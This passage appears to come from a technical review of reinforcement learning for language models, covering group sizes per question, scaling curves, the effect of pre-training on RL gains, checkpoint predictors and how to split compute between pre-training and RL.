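The experiments only weakly support this prediction. Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K with 1,024 rollouts per update and group sizes from 4 to 128. Groups of 32 had the highest average accuracy at every checkpoint from 300 to 800 updates, but most differences were not statistically significant over five runs. In single runs on MATH, a set of harder competition problems, a seven-billion-parameter model did best with groups of 64 when each update used 1,024 or 2,048 rollouts, and with groups of 128 when it used 4,096. At 4,096 rollouts, groups of 4, 8, 16 and 64 all scored between 76.9% and 77.1%, compared with 77.6% for groups of 128.

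The theory also gives a different answer if the number of questions per batch is fixed, as in Cheng and colleagues' main comparison. With a constant learning rate, Zhou and colleagues' bound on the remaining gap to the best model has two parts. The first is the initial gap, which shrinks by a constant factor with each update. The second is proportional to the gradient error and remains however many updates are made. Sampling more answers per question reduces the second part but leaves fewer updates for a given compute budget.

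For example, suppose the gap starts at 1, each update removes 1% of it, and the floor is 0.01 + 0.8/G. The remaining gap is then:

| Rollouts per place in the batch (G × M) | G = 4 | G = 16 | G = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| 100,000 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The best of the three group sizes rises from 4 to 16 to 128 as the budget grows. Increasing G further eventually stops helping, because the 0.01 comes from differences between questions and does not depend on G. This example reproduces the crossing curves without any interference, so the crossings alone are not evidence of interference. The problems that got worse during training are more direct evidence of it.

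Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, also fixed the number of rollouts per update. They compared groups of 8, 16, 24 and 32 rollouts per question on an eight-billion-parameter model, so larger groups meant fewer questions. The training curves were essentially the same, and they call the choice of group size "second-order". Bansal and colleagues likewise found that larger groups did not change the final result in their experiments on pre-training checkpoints.

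Khatri and colleagues tested only a fourfold range of group sizes, with 768 rollouts in their standard batch, and suggest that clearer differences might appear with much larger batches. Cheng and colleagues did find differences when they fixed the batch at 8,192 rollouts. The best group size rose with the number of updates on the easy set but rose and fell irregularly on the hard set.

Their results also show that G has an effect beyond changing the batch size. On the easy set, the held-out score varied by 9.2% across group sizes but only 1.9% across different numbers of questions per batch. On the hard set, the ranges were 3.1% and 2.2%, so neither choice mattered much more than the other.

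| Study | What stayed the same | Group sizes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 32 questions per batch in the main comparison | 8 to 2,048 | best G rises with compute, to 512 on easy and 128 on hard problems |
| Tan and colleagues | seven-billion-parameter models | 4 to 32 | best G rises with compute |
| Liu and colleagues | the starting model, after it had leveled off | 16 and 512 | only 512 brings further gains |
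| Zhou and colleagues | rollouts per update | 4 to 128 | best G between 32 and 128, with small differences |
| Khatri and colleagues | rollouts per update | 8 to 32 | almost no difference |

For a new model, Cheng and colleagues recommend first choosing G for the compute budget, then choosing the smallest number of questions per batch that keeps training stable, and using the remaining compute for updates. Developers without a curve for their own model and questions would have to measure one. With a moderate budget, the fixed-batch results suggest that they lose little by choosing any G between about 8 and 32.

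### Predicting where a run will level off

A short test can favor the wrong group size, because small groups often lead early and level off sooner. Khatri and colleagues try to predict the level a run will eventually reach. They describe the success rate R on held-out questions as a function of compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^γ)

Here R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and γ sets how steep the curve is. With γ = 2, close to the value for their best training method, the model has made 20% of the gain at half of C_mid, 80% at twice C_mid and 94% at four times C_mid.

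The researchers tested the formula in experiments totaling more than 400,000 processor-hours. In the largest experiment, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours and correctly predicted the run's course up to 100,000. Some changes raised the ceiling, including larger batches, longer answers and more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer. Others mainly affected how fast the model approached the ceiling. Three repetitions of the same run suggested an error margin of about 0.02 for the ceiling.

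Estimating the ceiling requires a run long enough for the curve to start flattening. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau typically appears only late in training, beyond the reach of most runs with limited compute. Before then, a simpler formula, in which the success rate grows with the logarithm of compute, fits about as well as one with a ceiling. Both formulas predicted mathematics results reliably up to twice the compute used for fitting, but were less reliable for coding and planning. Because the simpler formula has no ceiling, data that fit both equally well give little indication of where the success rate will level off.

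### Different group sizes for different questions

All these studies sampled the same number of answers to every question within a run. This is wasteful if the questions differ greatly in difficulty. A 95% chance of getting both correct and incorrect answers to a question requires 6 samples at a success rate of 50%, 59 at 5% and 299 at 1%. If a batch has 90 questions at 50% and 10 at 1%, sampling 299 answers to every question takes 29,900 samples in total. Sampling 6 answers to each of the easier questions and 299 to each of the harder ones takes 3,530, which is 88% fewer.

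This calculation assumes that the success rates are known, but they change during training. The program could instead sample one answer at a time and stop once it has both a correct and a wrong one. For a success rate p, this takes 1/p + 1/(1 − p) − 1 answers on average, which is 3 at a success rate of 50% and about 100 at 1%. The program would also need an upper limit, since it would never stop on a question the model cannot solve.

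Stopping in this way also distorts the group average. At a true success rate of 1%, correct answers would make up about 4% of a finished group on average, because many groups end soon after an early success. The program would have to correct for this or use the first answers only to decide how many to sample in a fresh group.

Rollouts can also be allocated to minimize noise in the estimate of a batch's average gradient, rather than to find rare successes. For this aim, standard sampling theory assigns rollouts in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), if the gradients are of similar length. A question with a 50% success rate then gets about five times as many rollouts as a question at 1%, whereas the mixed-group rule gives the 1% question about 50 times as many as the 50% question.

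Khatri and colleagues tested a simpler form of adaptive sampling. They permanently dropped a question once the model's success rate on it reached 90%, assuming that an easy question usually stays easy. At a 90% success rate, a group of 16 answers still contains both right and wrong answers 81% of the time, so the rule gives up some usable signal. Even so, the runs that dropped these questions reached a higher ceiling than those that kept sampling every question equally.

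## How does more pre-training change the starting point?

Sampling more answers helps reinforcement learning find rare successes, and more pre-training can make those successes less rare. Measuring this effect takes a lot of compute, because researchers have to run reinforcement learning on many checkpoints saved during pre-training. Two groups did this in 2026 with small models, one mainly in chess and the other in mathematics.

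### A small copy of the pipeline, built on chess

Chess takes little compute to study because even small models can learn to play it reasonably well, and a program can check every move. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pre-trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on human games from the website Lichess. Each move is four tokens, which give the piece, its starting square, its destination and any special feature such as check. The vocabulary has 81 tokens. At this stage the models learn which moves people tend to play, including bad ones.

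Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then taught the models to reason before moving. For each of 33,000 puzzles, a pre-trained model with 200 million parameters proposed several ways the game could continue. The model being fine-tuned learned to write out these continuations and then choose the best one. Its reasoning therefore consists entirely of chess moves.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers used GRPO with groups of eight rollouts on another 62,300 puzzles. A rollout received a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was right. They trained from 36 checkpoints of models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, for 1,000 to 5,000 updates each. They used the same recipe for every run, so differences in the results should come from model size and pre-training.

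### From pre-training loss to puzzle scores

Shen and colleagues summarize the results in one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

R is the model's pass@1 on puzzles of intermediate difficulty after C_RL operations of reinforcement learning. L is the pre-trained checkpoint's loss on games it has not seen, N is its number of parameters, and T is the number of tokens it was pre-trained on. C_ref is a reference amount of RL compute, 10²⁰ operations. When C_RL equals C_ref, the bracket is zero, so f(L) is the score at the reference amount. The slope g(N, T) is the increase in score for each tenfold increase in RL compute.

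The researchers fitted both functions to their runs. For the reference score they obtained

f(L) = 0.031 + 130 × exp(−12.85 × L)

so lowering the loss by 0.05 nearly doubles the exponential part. The slope has the form a + b log₁₀ T + c log₁₀ N, where b is about 0.017 and c is roughly half as large.

As an illustration, take two checkpoints of the same model, one with a loss of 0.55 and the other with ten times as many tokens and a loss of 0.50. The fitted f gives reference scores of 14.2% and 24.2%. Suppose the slopes are 0.025 and 0.042, which differ by the fitted 0.017. The formula then gives:

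| RL compute (operations) | Loss 0.55 | Loss 0.50 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 9.2% | 15.8% | 6.6 |
| 10¹⁹ | 11.7% | 20.0% | 8.3 |
| 10²⁰ | 14.2% | 24.2% | 10.0 |

The better checkpoint starts ahead, and its lead grows with RL. It reaches 15.8% with 10¹⁸ operations of RL compute. The weaker checkpoint would need about 440 times as much to match that, which is more than four times the largest amount in the study.

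Checkpoints with lower loss tend to have higher final scores, and the link is very close. Shen and colleagues measure it with a rank correlation, which has a size of 1 when two orderings match perfectly (or are exactly reversed) and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between loss and score is 0.93 in size at 10¹⁶ operations of reinforcement learning and 0.99 at 10²⁰. After SFT alone, it is slightly weaker, at 0.92.

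The slope is harder to predict. It rises with the logarithm of the number of tokens, with a correlation of 0.84. Under the fitted relation, going from 1 to 10 billion tokens adds as much to the slope as going from 10 to 100 billion. The paper's abstract describes the rise as approximately linear in the number of tokens itself, which would be a much stronger claim.

Extra tokens also lower the loss by less and less. The researchers fitted the usual formula for pre-training loss,

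L = E + A/N^α + B/T^β

in which E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. For chess, E is 0.412, which limits f to about 68%. The exponent β is 0.68, so doubling the tokens removes 38% of the last term. For ordinary language models, the paper cites a β of about 0.28, which makes the reduction only 18%. Language models should therefore need far more extra text than chess models for a comparable fall in this part of the loss.

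### How far the law can be trusted

To test the law, the researchers refitted it 36 times, each time leaving out one run and predicting that run's whole curve. The typical error was 1.0 percentage point when they supplied the measured loss, and 1.9 points when they had to estimate the loss from N and T. They also left out all the runs of one size at a time, and the error rose to 4.8 points for the largest size, 680 million parameters. Predictions for models larger than those in the study are probably at least that uncertain.

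The law treats the score as a straight line in the logarithm of RL compute, although the real curve must flatten eventually. In the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues use, the slope at any point is

γ × ln 10 × (A − R₀) × x(1 − x)

where A here is the ceiling, R₀ the starting score, γ the steepness, and x the share of the eventual gain made so far. The slope is largest halfway up and close to zero at both ends. A steeper slope after longer pre-training could therefore mean that the model has a higher ceiling, or merely that its run has come closer to the middle of the curve.

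Some evidence suggests that more pre-training raises the ceiling. Only the ten runs with 20 million parameters were long enough to flatten, and their estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47%. Checkpoints with lower loss generally had higher ceilings. On the easiest puzzles, however, the 200- and 680-million-parameter models soon approached the maximum score. Their slopes were therefore small despite their better pre-training, and the relation between slope and tokens became unreliable.

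A mistake in the fine-tuning also complicates comparisons between model sizes. The code did not apply an intended adjustment for texts longer than those in pre-training. Fixing this mistake improved the fine-tuned scores, especially for the smaller models.

### The same pattern in mathematics

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with text. They pre-trained a language model with about one billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, 70% of them from a collection of mathematical web pages, and saved 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They trained each checkpoint on another 5 billion tokens while lowering the learning rate to zero, then ran SFT on about 860,000 worked solutions and up to 3,000 updates of GRPO, again with groups of eight.

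The pattern was the same as in chess. Checkpoints with lower loss scored higher on 500 held-out problems for the same amount of RL compute, and this relation became tighter as RL compute increased. The slope rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the token count.

This replication is weaker evidence than the chess experiment because all 14 checkpoints come from one training run of one model. The loss fell as the number of training tokens rose, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. It also does not test the effect of model size. The researchers call it a qualitative case study and warn that the numbers from chess should not be applied to language models.

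### Reinforcement learning after four billion tokens

Bansal and colleagues looked for the earliest point in pre-training at which reinforcement learning starts to help. They pre-trained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematical. This is more than the 20 billion suggested by a common rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. From each checkpoint they trained three models until they stopped improving: one with reinforcement learning alone, one with SFT alone, and one with SFT followed by reinforcement learning. SFT used one worked solution per problem, while reinforcement learning used only the final answers to grade groups of 32 sampled answers per problem.

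The mixed-group formula makes it less surprising that GSM8K accuracy rose from about 2% to about 18% after 4 billion tokens. If the success rate were 2% on every question, 48% of groups of 32 answers would contain both correct and incorrect ones. The true share was probably lower, because success rates differ between questions and the checkpoint scored 2% only with eight solved examples in its prompt.

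Some runs from checkpoints pre-trained on fewer than 10 billion tokens failed, but the failures didn't show in the training reward. In one failed run from the 4-billion-token checkpoint, the training reward rose almost exactly as it did in a successful run. On held-out questions, though, the reward stopped rising at about 0.1, the amount given for correct formatting alone. Pass@1 on GSM8K barely improved, and pass@32 fell. A developer could have noticed the problem only by testing the model on held-out questions during training.

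By 10 billion tokens the failures had disappeared, and reinforcement learning alone matched SFT followed by reinforcement learning. It also beat SFT alone on pass@1, although the model had never seen a worked solution in this stage. This advantage depended on worked solutions being scarce. When the researchers fine-tuned on all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, SFT alone beat reinforcement learning on pass@8 and pass@32, and SFT followed by reinforcement learning had the highest pass@1.

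Starting reinforcement learning early worked less well in other experiments. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), transformers trained to multiply numbers gained nothing from reinforcement learning if it began too early in pre-training. Shen and colleagues report only limited gains when starting from weakly pre-trained chess models. These results need not conflict with the one on GSM8K. A rise from 2% to 18% is large for the checkpoint, but the model still fails more than four out of five problems, and further pre-training might have helped it more for the same compute.

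### Relevant text and larger models

Direct reinforcement learning worked less well on MATH, the set of harder competition problems. It improved the checkpoints, but did worse than SFT followed by reinforcement learning throughout pre-training. To improve these results, Bansal and colleagues pre-trained two new models from scratch. One had four billion parameters and trained on the same 50 billion tokens. The other kept the original size of one billion parameters but trained on an extra 10 billion tokens heavy in mathematics and reasoning.

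The larger model scored higher both before and after reinforcement learning, but it improved no more than the original model did. The model with extra mathematical text improved substantially more. On MATH, it matched SFT alone and came closer to SFT followed by reinforcement learning. It also took much less compute to pre-train, since training four times the parameters on 50 billion tokens takes about 3.3 times as much compute as training the original size on 60 billion.

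Part of this advantage may come from the kind of text. More than 1.1 billion of the extra tokens were solutions to MATH-style problems, some written as conversations and some as programs. The model had therefore already practiced something close to the task, much as it would in SFT. The researchers did not train a model on 10 billion extra tokens of general text, so the experiment does not separate the effect of relevant text from the effect of more text.

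The chess results support the same conclusion, since the number of tokens affected the slope about twice as much as model size did. However, the pre-training data in that study differed only in amount, not in the kind of games. Together, the studies suggest that a developer who wants larger gains from reinforcement learning should look first at the pre-training data. Neither study shows that this holds for models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

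### Extra rollouts for a weak model

If an early checkpoint rarely succeeds, an obvious remedy is to sample more answers per question. Bansal and colleagues tested this with groups of 5 and 64 answers. They imitated early checkpoints by choosing hard questions, rather than using the checkpoints themselves. They sampled 64 answers to each question from a one-billion-parameter model, and put questions with at most 8 correct answers in a hard set and those with at least 16 in an easy set. Each training set contained 10,000 questions.

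Both group sizes led to similar final scores on GSM8K. Groups of 64 needed fewer questions to reach them, but groups of 5 generally needed less compute, especially for pass@8 after training on the hard set. This may be because the same number of rollouts yields more mixed groups when the groups are small. At a success rate of 5%, a group of 64 is mixed 96% of the time and a group of 5 only 23% of the time. But 64 rollouts make almost 13 groups of 5, about three of which will be mixed, and these come from different questions.

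The test does not cover the most difficult case, because an early pre-training checkpoint may lack skills that a later checkpoint has even on questions that are hard for the later one. When successes were moderately rare, though, larger groups did not make up for a weaker start.

### Fine-tuning changes what reinforcement learning appears to do

Bansal and colleagues also compared pass@1 with pass@32 on GSM8K. Starting from a base checkpoint, reinforcement learning raised both, which they call expansion. When SFT came first, it raised pass@32 considerably. Reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32, which they call sharpening. They suggest that SFT on the same questions had already shown the model the solutions it would otherwise have discovered.

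The labels describe a change from a starting point, so they can be misleading about the final result. From 10 billion tokens on, the two routes ended with similar pass@32. Reinforcement learning alone raised it in one step, whereas the route with SFT raised it during SFT and then lost a little. A higher pass@32 is also only limited evidence of new ability, since 32 attempts can miss answers that the model could already produce, but rarely.

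The two routes differed more clearly outside mathematics. On six general benchmarks, SFT lowered scores by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged. The researchers then combined the two methods by averaging one update from each at every step. Among the methods that used one solution per problem, the combination gave the highest pass@32 at every checkpoint and preserved the general scores, but its pass@1 was lower than either method's alone.

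### Which measurement predicts a good start?

Before paying for reinforcement learning, developers would like to know which checkpoint to choose. Pre-training loss predicts the result very well in the chess experiment, where all the models learned from the same kind of data. Bansal and colleagues found that the base model's pass@k is also useful, since checkpoints with higher pass@k generally scored higher after reinforcement learning. But their checkpoints come from only a few pre-training runs, and almost any measure of ability would rise during such a run.

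In the chess experiments, an exponential function of the pre-training loss explains 77% of the variation in pass@1 after SFT and 89% of the variation in pass@16. Loss is therefore a better predictor of whether a model can find a solution in several attempts than of how reliably it does so. But according to coverage theory, two models with equal loss can spread their errors very differently across questions, so loss isn't always a reliable guide.

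Accuracy after SFT, the measure developers most often use, can lead them to choose the wrong checkpoint. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) used more than a million processor-hours to train hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, varying the SFT and then applying the same reinforcement learning. In one comparison, training on the same examples eight times instead of twice raised the score after SFT but clearly lowered it after reinforcement learning. Training on only the shortest examples also raised the SFT score quickly and left less room for later improvement.

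The researchers compared three predictors of the final average score on seven mathematics benchmarks. These are the rank correlations:

| What varied in SFT | Model | Pass@1 | Loss on held-out solutions | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama-3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama-3 8B | 0.69 | not comparable | 0.94 |
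| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo 12B | 0.70 | not comparable | 0.98 |

Pass@1 is still informative, but pass@64 ranks the models much more accurately. The loss in this table is measured on solutions like those used in SFT, and it rises when a model memorizes its examples. It is not comparable across models fine-tuned on different collections, because some collections are harder to predict. The correlations also don't directly measure the effect of pre-training, since every model in a row started from the same pre-trained model.

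Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, found more support for using SFT scores as a predictor. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter language model on different mixtures of chess data, and the models with higher scores after SFT tended to finish higher after reinforcement learning. Two other significant predictors were the share of legal moves among those mentioned in the model's reasoning and the quality of that reasoning as judged by another language model. The result for SFT scores fits the correlations of about 0.7 that Kang and colleagues found for pass@1. A higher SFT score is usually a good sign, but it becomes unreliable when it results from training repeatedly on the same examples.

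In an extreme case, models with higher SFT scores tended to do worse in reinforcement learning. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter coding model for between 1 and 5.8 passes over its examples. Pass@1 after fine-tuning rose from 15.1% to 18.7%, but the best pass@10 reached during reinforcement learning fell from 80.6% to 48.1%. Pass@64 was little help in predicting this drop, since it stayed between 90% and 93% before reinforcement learning. The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities fell by almost half, and models with higher entropy tended to do better later, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with −0.75 for pass@1.

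The inversion was smaller at the end of training than at the peak. On a final test with 128 answers per problem, the least fine-tuned model had a pass@10 score of 59.7% and the most fine-tuned model had 55.3%. All these tests used only 40 problems. A second coding model, with 6.7 billion parameters, showed no inversion. It started with success rates of 35% to 41%, high enough for nearly all groups of eight to be mixed on a typical question. Low entropy is therefore a reason to examine a checkpoint more closely, but no entropy value yet separates good starting points from bad ones in general.

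### Predicting improvement on single problems

A measure that ranks whole models well may still poorly predict which problems a model will get better at through reinforcement learning. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) examined this with 18 trained models, ten from one starting model with 1.5 billion parameters and eight from another. Most had gone through reinforcement learning, and two had learned from another model's feedback. Duan chose problems that the starting model solved at least once but no more than about 10% of the time, and measured how much each trained model improved on them.

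When different groups trained models from the same starting model, mostly the same problems improved. But a problem's starting success rate only weakly predicted its improvement, with rank correlations of 0.19 and 0.29, partly because all the chosen problems had low starting rates that varied little. Even the best predictors available before training, including the likelihood of a correct solution and a larger model's success rate, captured only 30% and 24% of the predictable variation in the gains, compared with 54% and 58% for final accuracy.

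Final accuracy is easier to predict than the gain from reinforcement learning because it includes what the model could already do. The correlation of 0.99 in the chess experiment is also for final scores, so it does not show that the gain can be predicted as precisely.

The improvements depended heavily on the starting model. On problems that both starting models could sometimes solve, their gains had a correlation of only 0.25. DeepSeek made one model by fine-tuning the other on long worked solutions, so the difference arose after their shared pre-training. A new run's gains were best predicted by those of an existing model that another group had trained from the same starting model. The average correlations were 0.52 and 0.34, compared with 0.36 and 0.17 for the best signal from the starting model.

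Developers of a newly pre-trained model do not have that option. They can measure its loss with little compute by running it once over held-out text, but estimating pass@64 as Kang and colleagues did, with 256 answers per problem, requires generating 128,000 answers for a test of 500 problems. As the Gemma model's rare successes showed, a pass@64 of zero also does not rule out later improvement. When pass@64 is zero, Qu proposes giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and recording how often it completes the rest. A model that needs only one step is presumably closer to a first success than one that needs nearly all of them, but Qu's experiments do not test whether this measure predicts the outcome of reinforcement learning.

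## How should compute be divided between pre-training and reinforcement learning?

More pre-training gives reinforcement learning a better starting point, but on a fixed budget it leaves less compute for that stage. Developers therefore have to decide when to switch from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

### Equal gains from the last unit

Suppose a developer has a fixed amount of compute to divide between pre-training and reinforcement learning. If moving one unit of compute from one stage to the other would raise the final score, the developer has spent too much on the first. At the best split, moving a unit in either direction doesn't help, so the last unit spent on each stage adds the same amount to the score.

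For example, suppose that each tenfold increase in pre-training adds 12 points and each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds 4:

score = constant + 12 log₁₀ P + 4 log₁₀ R

If a budget of 100 units of compute is split 90 to 10 between pre-training and reinforcement learning, moving one unit to reinforcement learning gains 0.17 points from the extra reinforcement learning and loses 0.06 from the reduced pre-training. At 75 to 25, the gain and the loss are both about 0.07, so this is the best split. In general, let the two numbers be a for pre-training and b for reinforcement learning, and let P and R be the compute spent on each. The last unit spent on each adds the same number of points when a/P = b/R, which gives reinforcement learning a share of b/(a + b).

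Reinforcement learning gets a quarter of the compute here, even though a tenfold increase in it adds only a third as many points as a tenfold increase in pre-training. This is because multiplying a smaller amount by ten takes less compute. The best share in this case is the same for every budget. It would rise with the budget only if the returns to pre-training faded faster than those to reinforcement learning. Small departures from the best share barely lower the score. A share of 15% lowers it by 0.2 points and one of 40% by 0.3, although a share of 5% lowers it by 1.6.

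### The best split in chess

The formula treats the two stages as independent, but in the chess experiments longer pre-training also made reinforcement learning more productive. Shen and colleagues used those experiments to measure the best split directly. For each total budget, they looked for the combination of checkpoint and amount of reinforcement learning that gave the highest pass@1.

Compute here is measured in arithmetic operations. A model with N parameters needs about 6N operations for each token of pre-training. A rollout token takes about 10N: 2N to generate it, 2N to compute its probability under the reference model, and 6N to update the model. Each rollout token therefore uses about as much compute as 1.67 pre-training tokens.

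For the model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at low budgets to 32% at high ones. At low budgets, starting reinforcement learning earlier did not make up for the weaker checkpoint. At higher budgets, extra pre-training improved the checkpoint less and less, so it was better to use more of the compute for reinforcement learning.

The researchers used their scaling law to predict the best split for budgets and model sizes they had not tried. They searched about 400 splits for each combination of 13 model sizes and 260 budgets. At the budget where a model with 50 million parameters first becomes the best choice, the predicted share for reinforcement learning is about 20% of the compute. At the corresponding budget for a model with 680 million parameters, it is about 28%. The share rises more slowly than it does for the 20-million-parameter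 model alone, probably because a growing budget also allows a larger model, which keeps pre-training useful for longer.

The exact percentages are uncertain because many splits had predicted scores within half a percentage point of the best, while the law's typical error is one to two points. The upward trend is less uncertain, since the whole range of near-best shares rose as the budget grew.

The best split also depends on how performance is measured. In the larger models, reinforcement learning left pass@16 nearly unchanged and sometimes lowered it slightly, so additional pre-training often improved pass@16 more than the same compute spent on reinforcement learning. A developer who plans to sample many answers and check them should therefore pre-train for longer than one who needs the first answer to be right.

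### From chess to larger models

Shen and colleagues' warning about applying numbers from chess to language models covers these percentages too, partly because every chess puzzle has a single correct solution. It is unclear whether the best share would be higher or lower for language models. Loss falls more slowly with extra text in language than in chess, but extra text also stays useful for longer.

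A theoretical model raises doubts about the upward trend. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) reduce each stage to a single-layer network. During pre-training, the network learns which features of the data matter. It then makes sequences of six yes-or-no decisions. SFT corrects every decision, though some of the corrections are wrong, while reinforcement learning gives a reward only if all six are right. A network that guesses at random earns this reward once in 64 attempts on average.

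When the researchers optimized all three stages together, pre-training received the largest share of compute at every budget. The best share for reinforcement learning rose with the budget and then fell, because longer SFT also improved the level that reinforcement learning eventually reached. When the SFT corrections contained more errors, the best split gave more compute to reinforcement learning. The network is far simpler than a language model, but the result shows that a share that rises over one range of budgets may not keep rising at larger ones.

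Studies that cover only reinforcement learning (RL) cannot settle how to divide compute between RL and pre-training. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* (2025) points out that the scaling curves of Khatri and colleagues do not show developers which base model to choose for a given total compute budget. In that study, a larger model surpassed the eight-billion-parameter model with one-sixth as much RL compute, but the comparison leaves out the compute used to pre-train the larger model.

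Some evidence from the largest models comes from Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pre-training loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists the loss of several OpenAI models together with their scores on a general index of capability:

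| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had much better pre-training than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. The reasoning model o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, so later training made a large difference at this scale. However, the table does not show the marginal returns to compute, because it omits the compute used for each gain, and o1 and o3 also write much longer answers.

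### Diminishing returns in every stage

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) measured the returns to each stage separately by training more than 100 language models from scratch and varying one stage at a time. The models had up to four billion parameters. They used PPO instead of GRPO for reinforcement learning.

General pre-training brought rapidly diminishing returns beyond about 80 to 160 tokens per parameter. The one-billion-parameter model averaged 46% on language tasks after 20 billion tokens and 52% after 80 billion, but the next 80 billion added less than a point. In mathematics, after supervised fine-tuning, the accuracy of the most common answer among 16 samples rose from 8% to 15% between 20 and 80 billion tokens, but reached only 17% at 320 billion. Reinforcement learning raised these scores, but longer pre-training still brought little further benefit.

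The kind of text mattered more than the amount. After SFT, the model pre-trained on 160 billion general tokens solved 6% of the problems in a cleaned-up version of GSM8K. Training on another 50 billion tokens, 42 billion of them mathematical, raised this to 21% and took about a third as much compute as the original pre-training. Without these extra tokens, reinforcement learning sometimes gave worse results than SFT alone. Reinforcement learning helped more as the amount of mathematical text increased.

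Reinforcement learning also had limits. Accuracy peaked after about 8 to 16 passes through 100,000 questions, but pass@16, the share of questions solved at least once in 16 attempts, fell considerably after the fourth pass. The passes in between therefore sharpened the model, making it more accurate on average while reducing the share of questions it could solve in 16 attempts.

The choice also depends on model size. With the same pre-training compute, a one-billion-parameter model trained on 320 billion tokens scored 20.1% on mathematics after reinforcement learning, while a four-billion-parameter model trained on 80 billion tokens scored 15.7%. But the larger model scored 27.8% when it was trained on 160 billion tokens. The larger model did better only once it had enough text, so a developer has to choose the model's size and the length of each stage together.

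Qi and colleagues did not hold the total compute budget fixed across stages, so their results do not show the best split. They do suggest that a developer should stop training a small model on general text once it has seen 160 tokens per parameter, because more general text is then probably the least useful way to spend additional compute.

### Mid-training within a fixed budget

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) divided a fixed budget between mid-training, rather than pre-training, and reinforcement learning. They generated arithmetic word problems and measured difficulty by the number of operations needed. They first pre-trained a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Problems with 11 to 14 operations were then at the edge of the model's competence, meaning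 it solved some of them in 128 attempts. It almost never solved problems with 15 to 20 operations.

Both later stages used problems with 11 to 14 operations. Mid-training taught the model to predict the text of worked solutions, while reinforcement learning sampled six answers per question. Six answers at the maximum length of 2,048 tokens each used as much compute as mid-training on 20,480 tokens. The researchers gave reinforcement learning 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the compute budget. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right.

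On problems at the edge of competence, giving reinforcement learning 20% of the compute produced the best pass@1. Mid-training alone also beat the runs that used most or all of the compute for reinforcement learning. On harder problems, an 80% share did better on both pass@1 and pass@128. Zhang and colleagues found that some mid-training still helped there, since combining the stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. Developers should therefore use more compute for mid-training if they want reliable answers to familiar kinds of problem, and more for reinforcement learning if they want the model to solve harder ones.

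The choice of training problems also affects how much a given amount of compute improves the model. Without mid-training, reinforcement learning on problems at the edge of the model's competence raised pass@128 on harder problems by up to 42 percentage points. On problems within the pre-training range, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever problems the researchers used for training. They recommend choosing problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves, and testing again as it improves.

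A small amount of relevant pre-training can matter more than a large amount of reinforcement learning. In another experiment, half of the reinforcement learning questions described an unfamiliar setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. Reinforcement learning carried the model's skills over to that setting when simple problems set there made up 1% of the pre-training text, but not when they made up 0.1% or less. At 1%, the skills carried over even to problems with 20 operations.

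These problems are much more uniform than real mathematics, and the model is tiny. But *OctoThinker* also reports a consistent benefit from more mid-training in ordinary language models. Its recipe used 200 billion tokens, followed by 20 billion in each of three variants. This brought models that had responded poorly to reinforcement learning closer to the Qwen family, which responds well.

### What developers disclose

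Few developers publish how they divide their compute, and the published figures count different things. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives one total for SFT and reinforcement learning. For *Olmo 3*, Ettinger and colleagues report costs equivalent to about 1.4 million processor-hours, and the team later extended the larger model's reinforcement learning by 21 days on 224 processors. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) and *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describe models for Indian languages and Cantonese, count only the stages after the original pre-training.

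| Model | Processor-hours | Share of the reported total | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5,000 | 0.2% | SFT and reinforcement learning |
| Indic model | 763 | 1.4% | the released reinforcement learning run |
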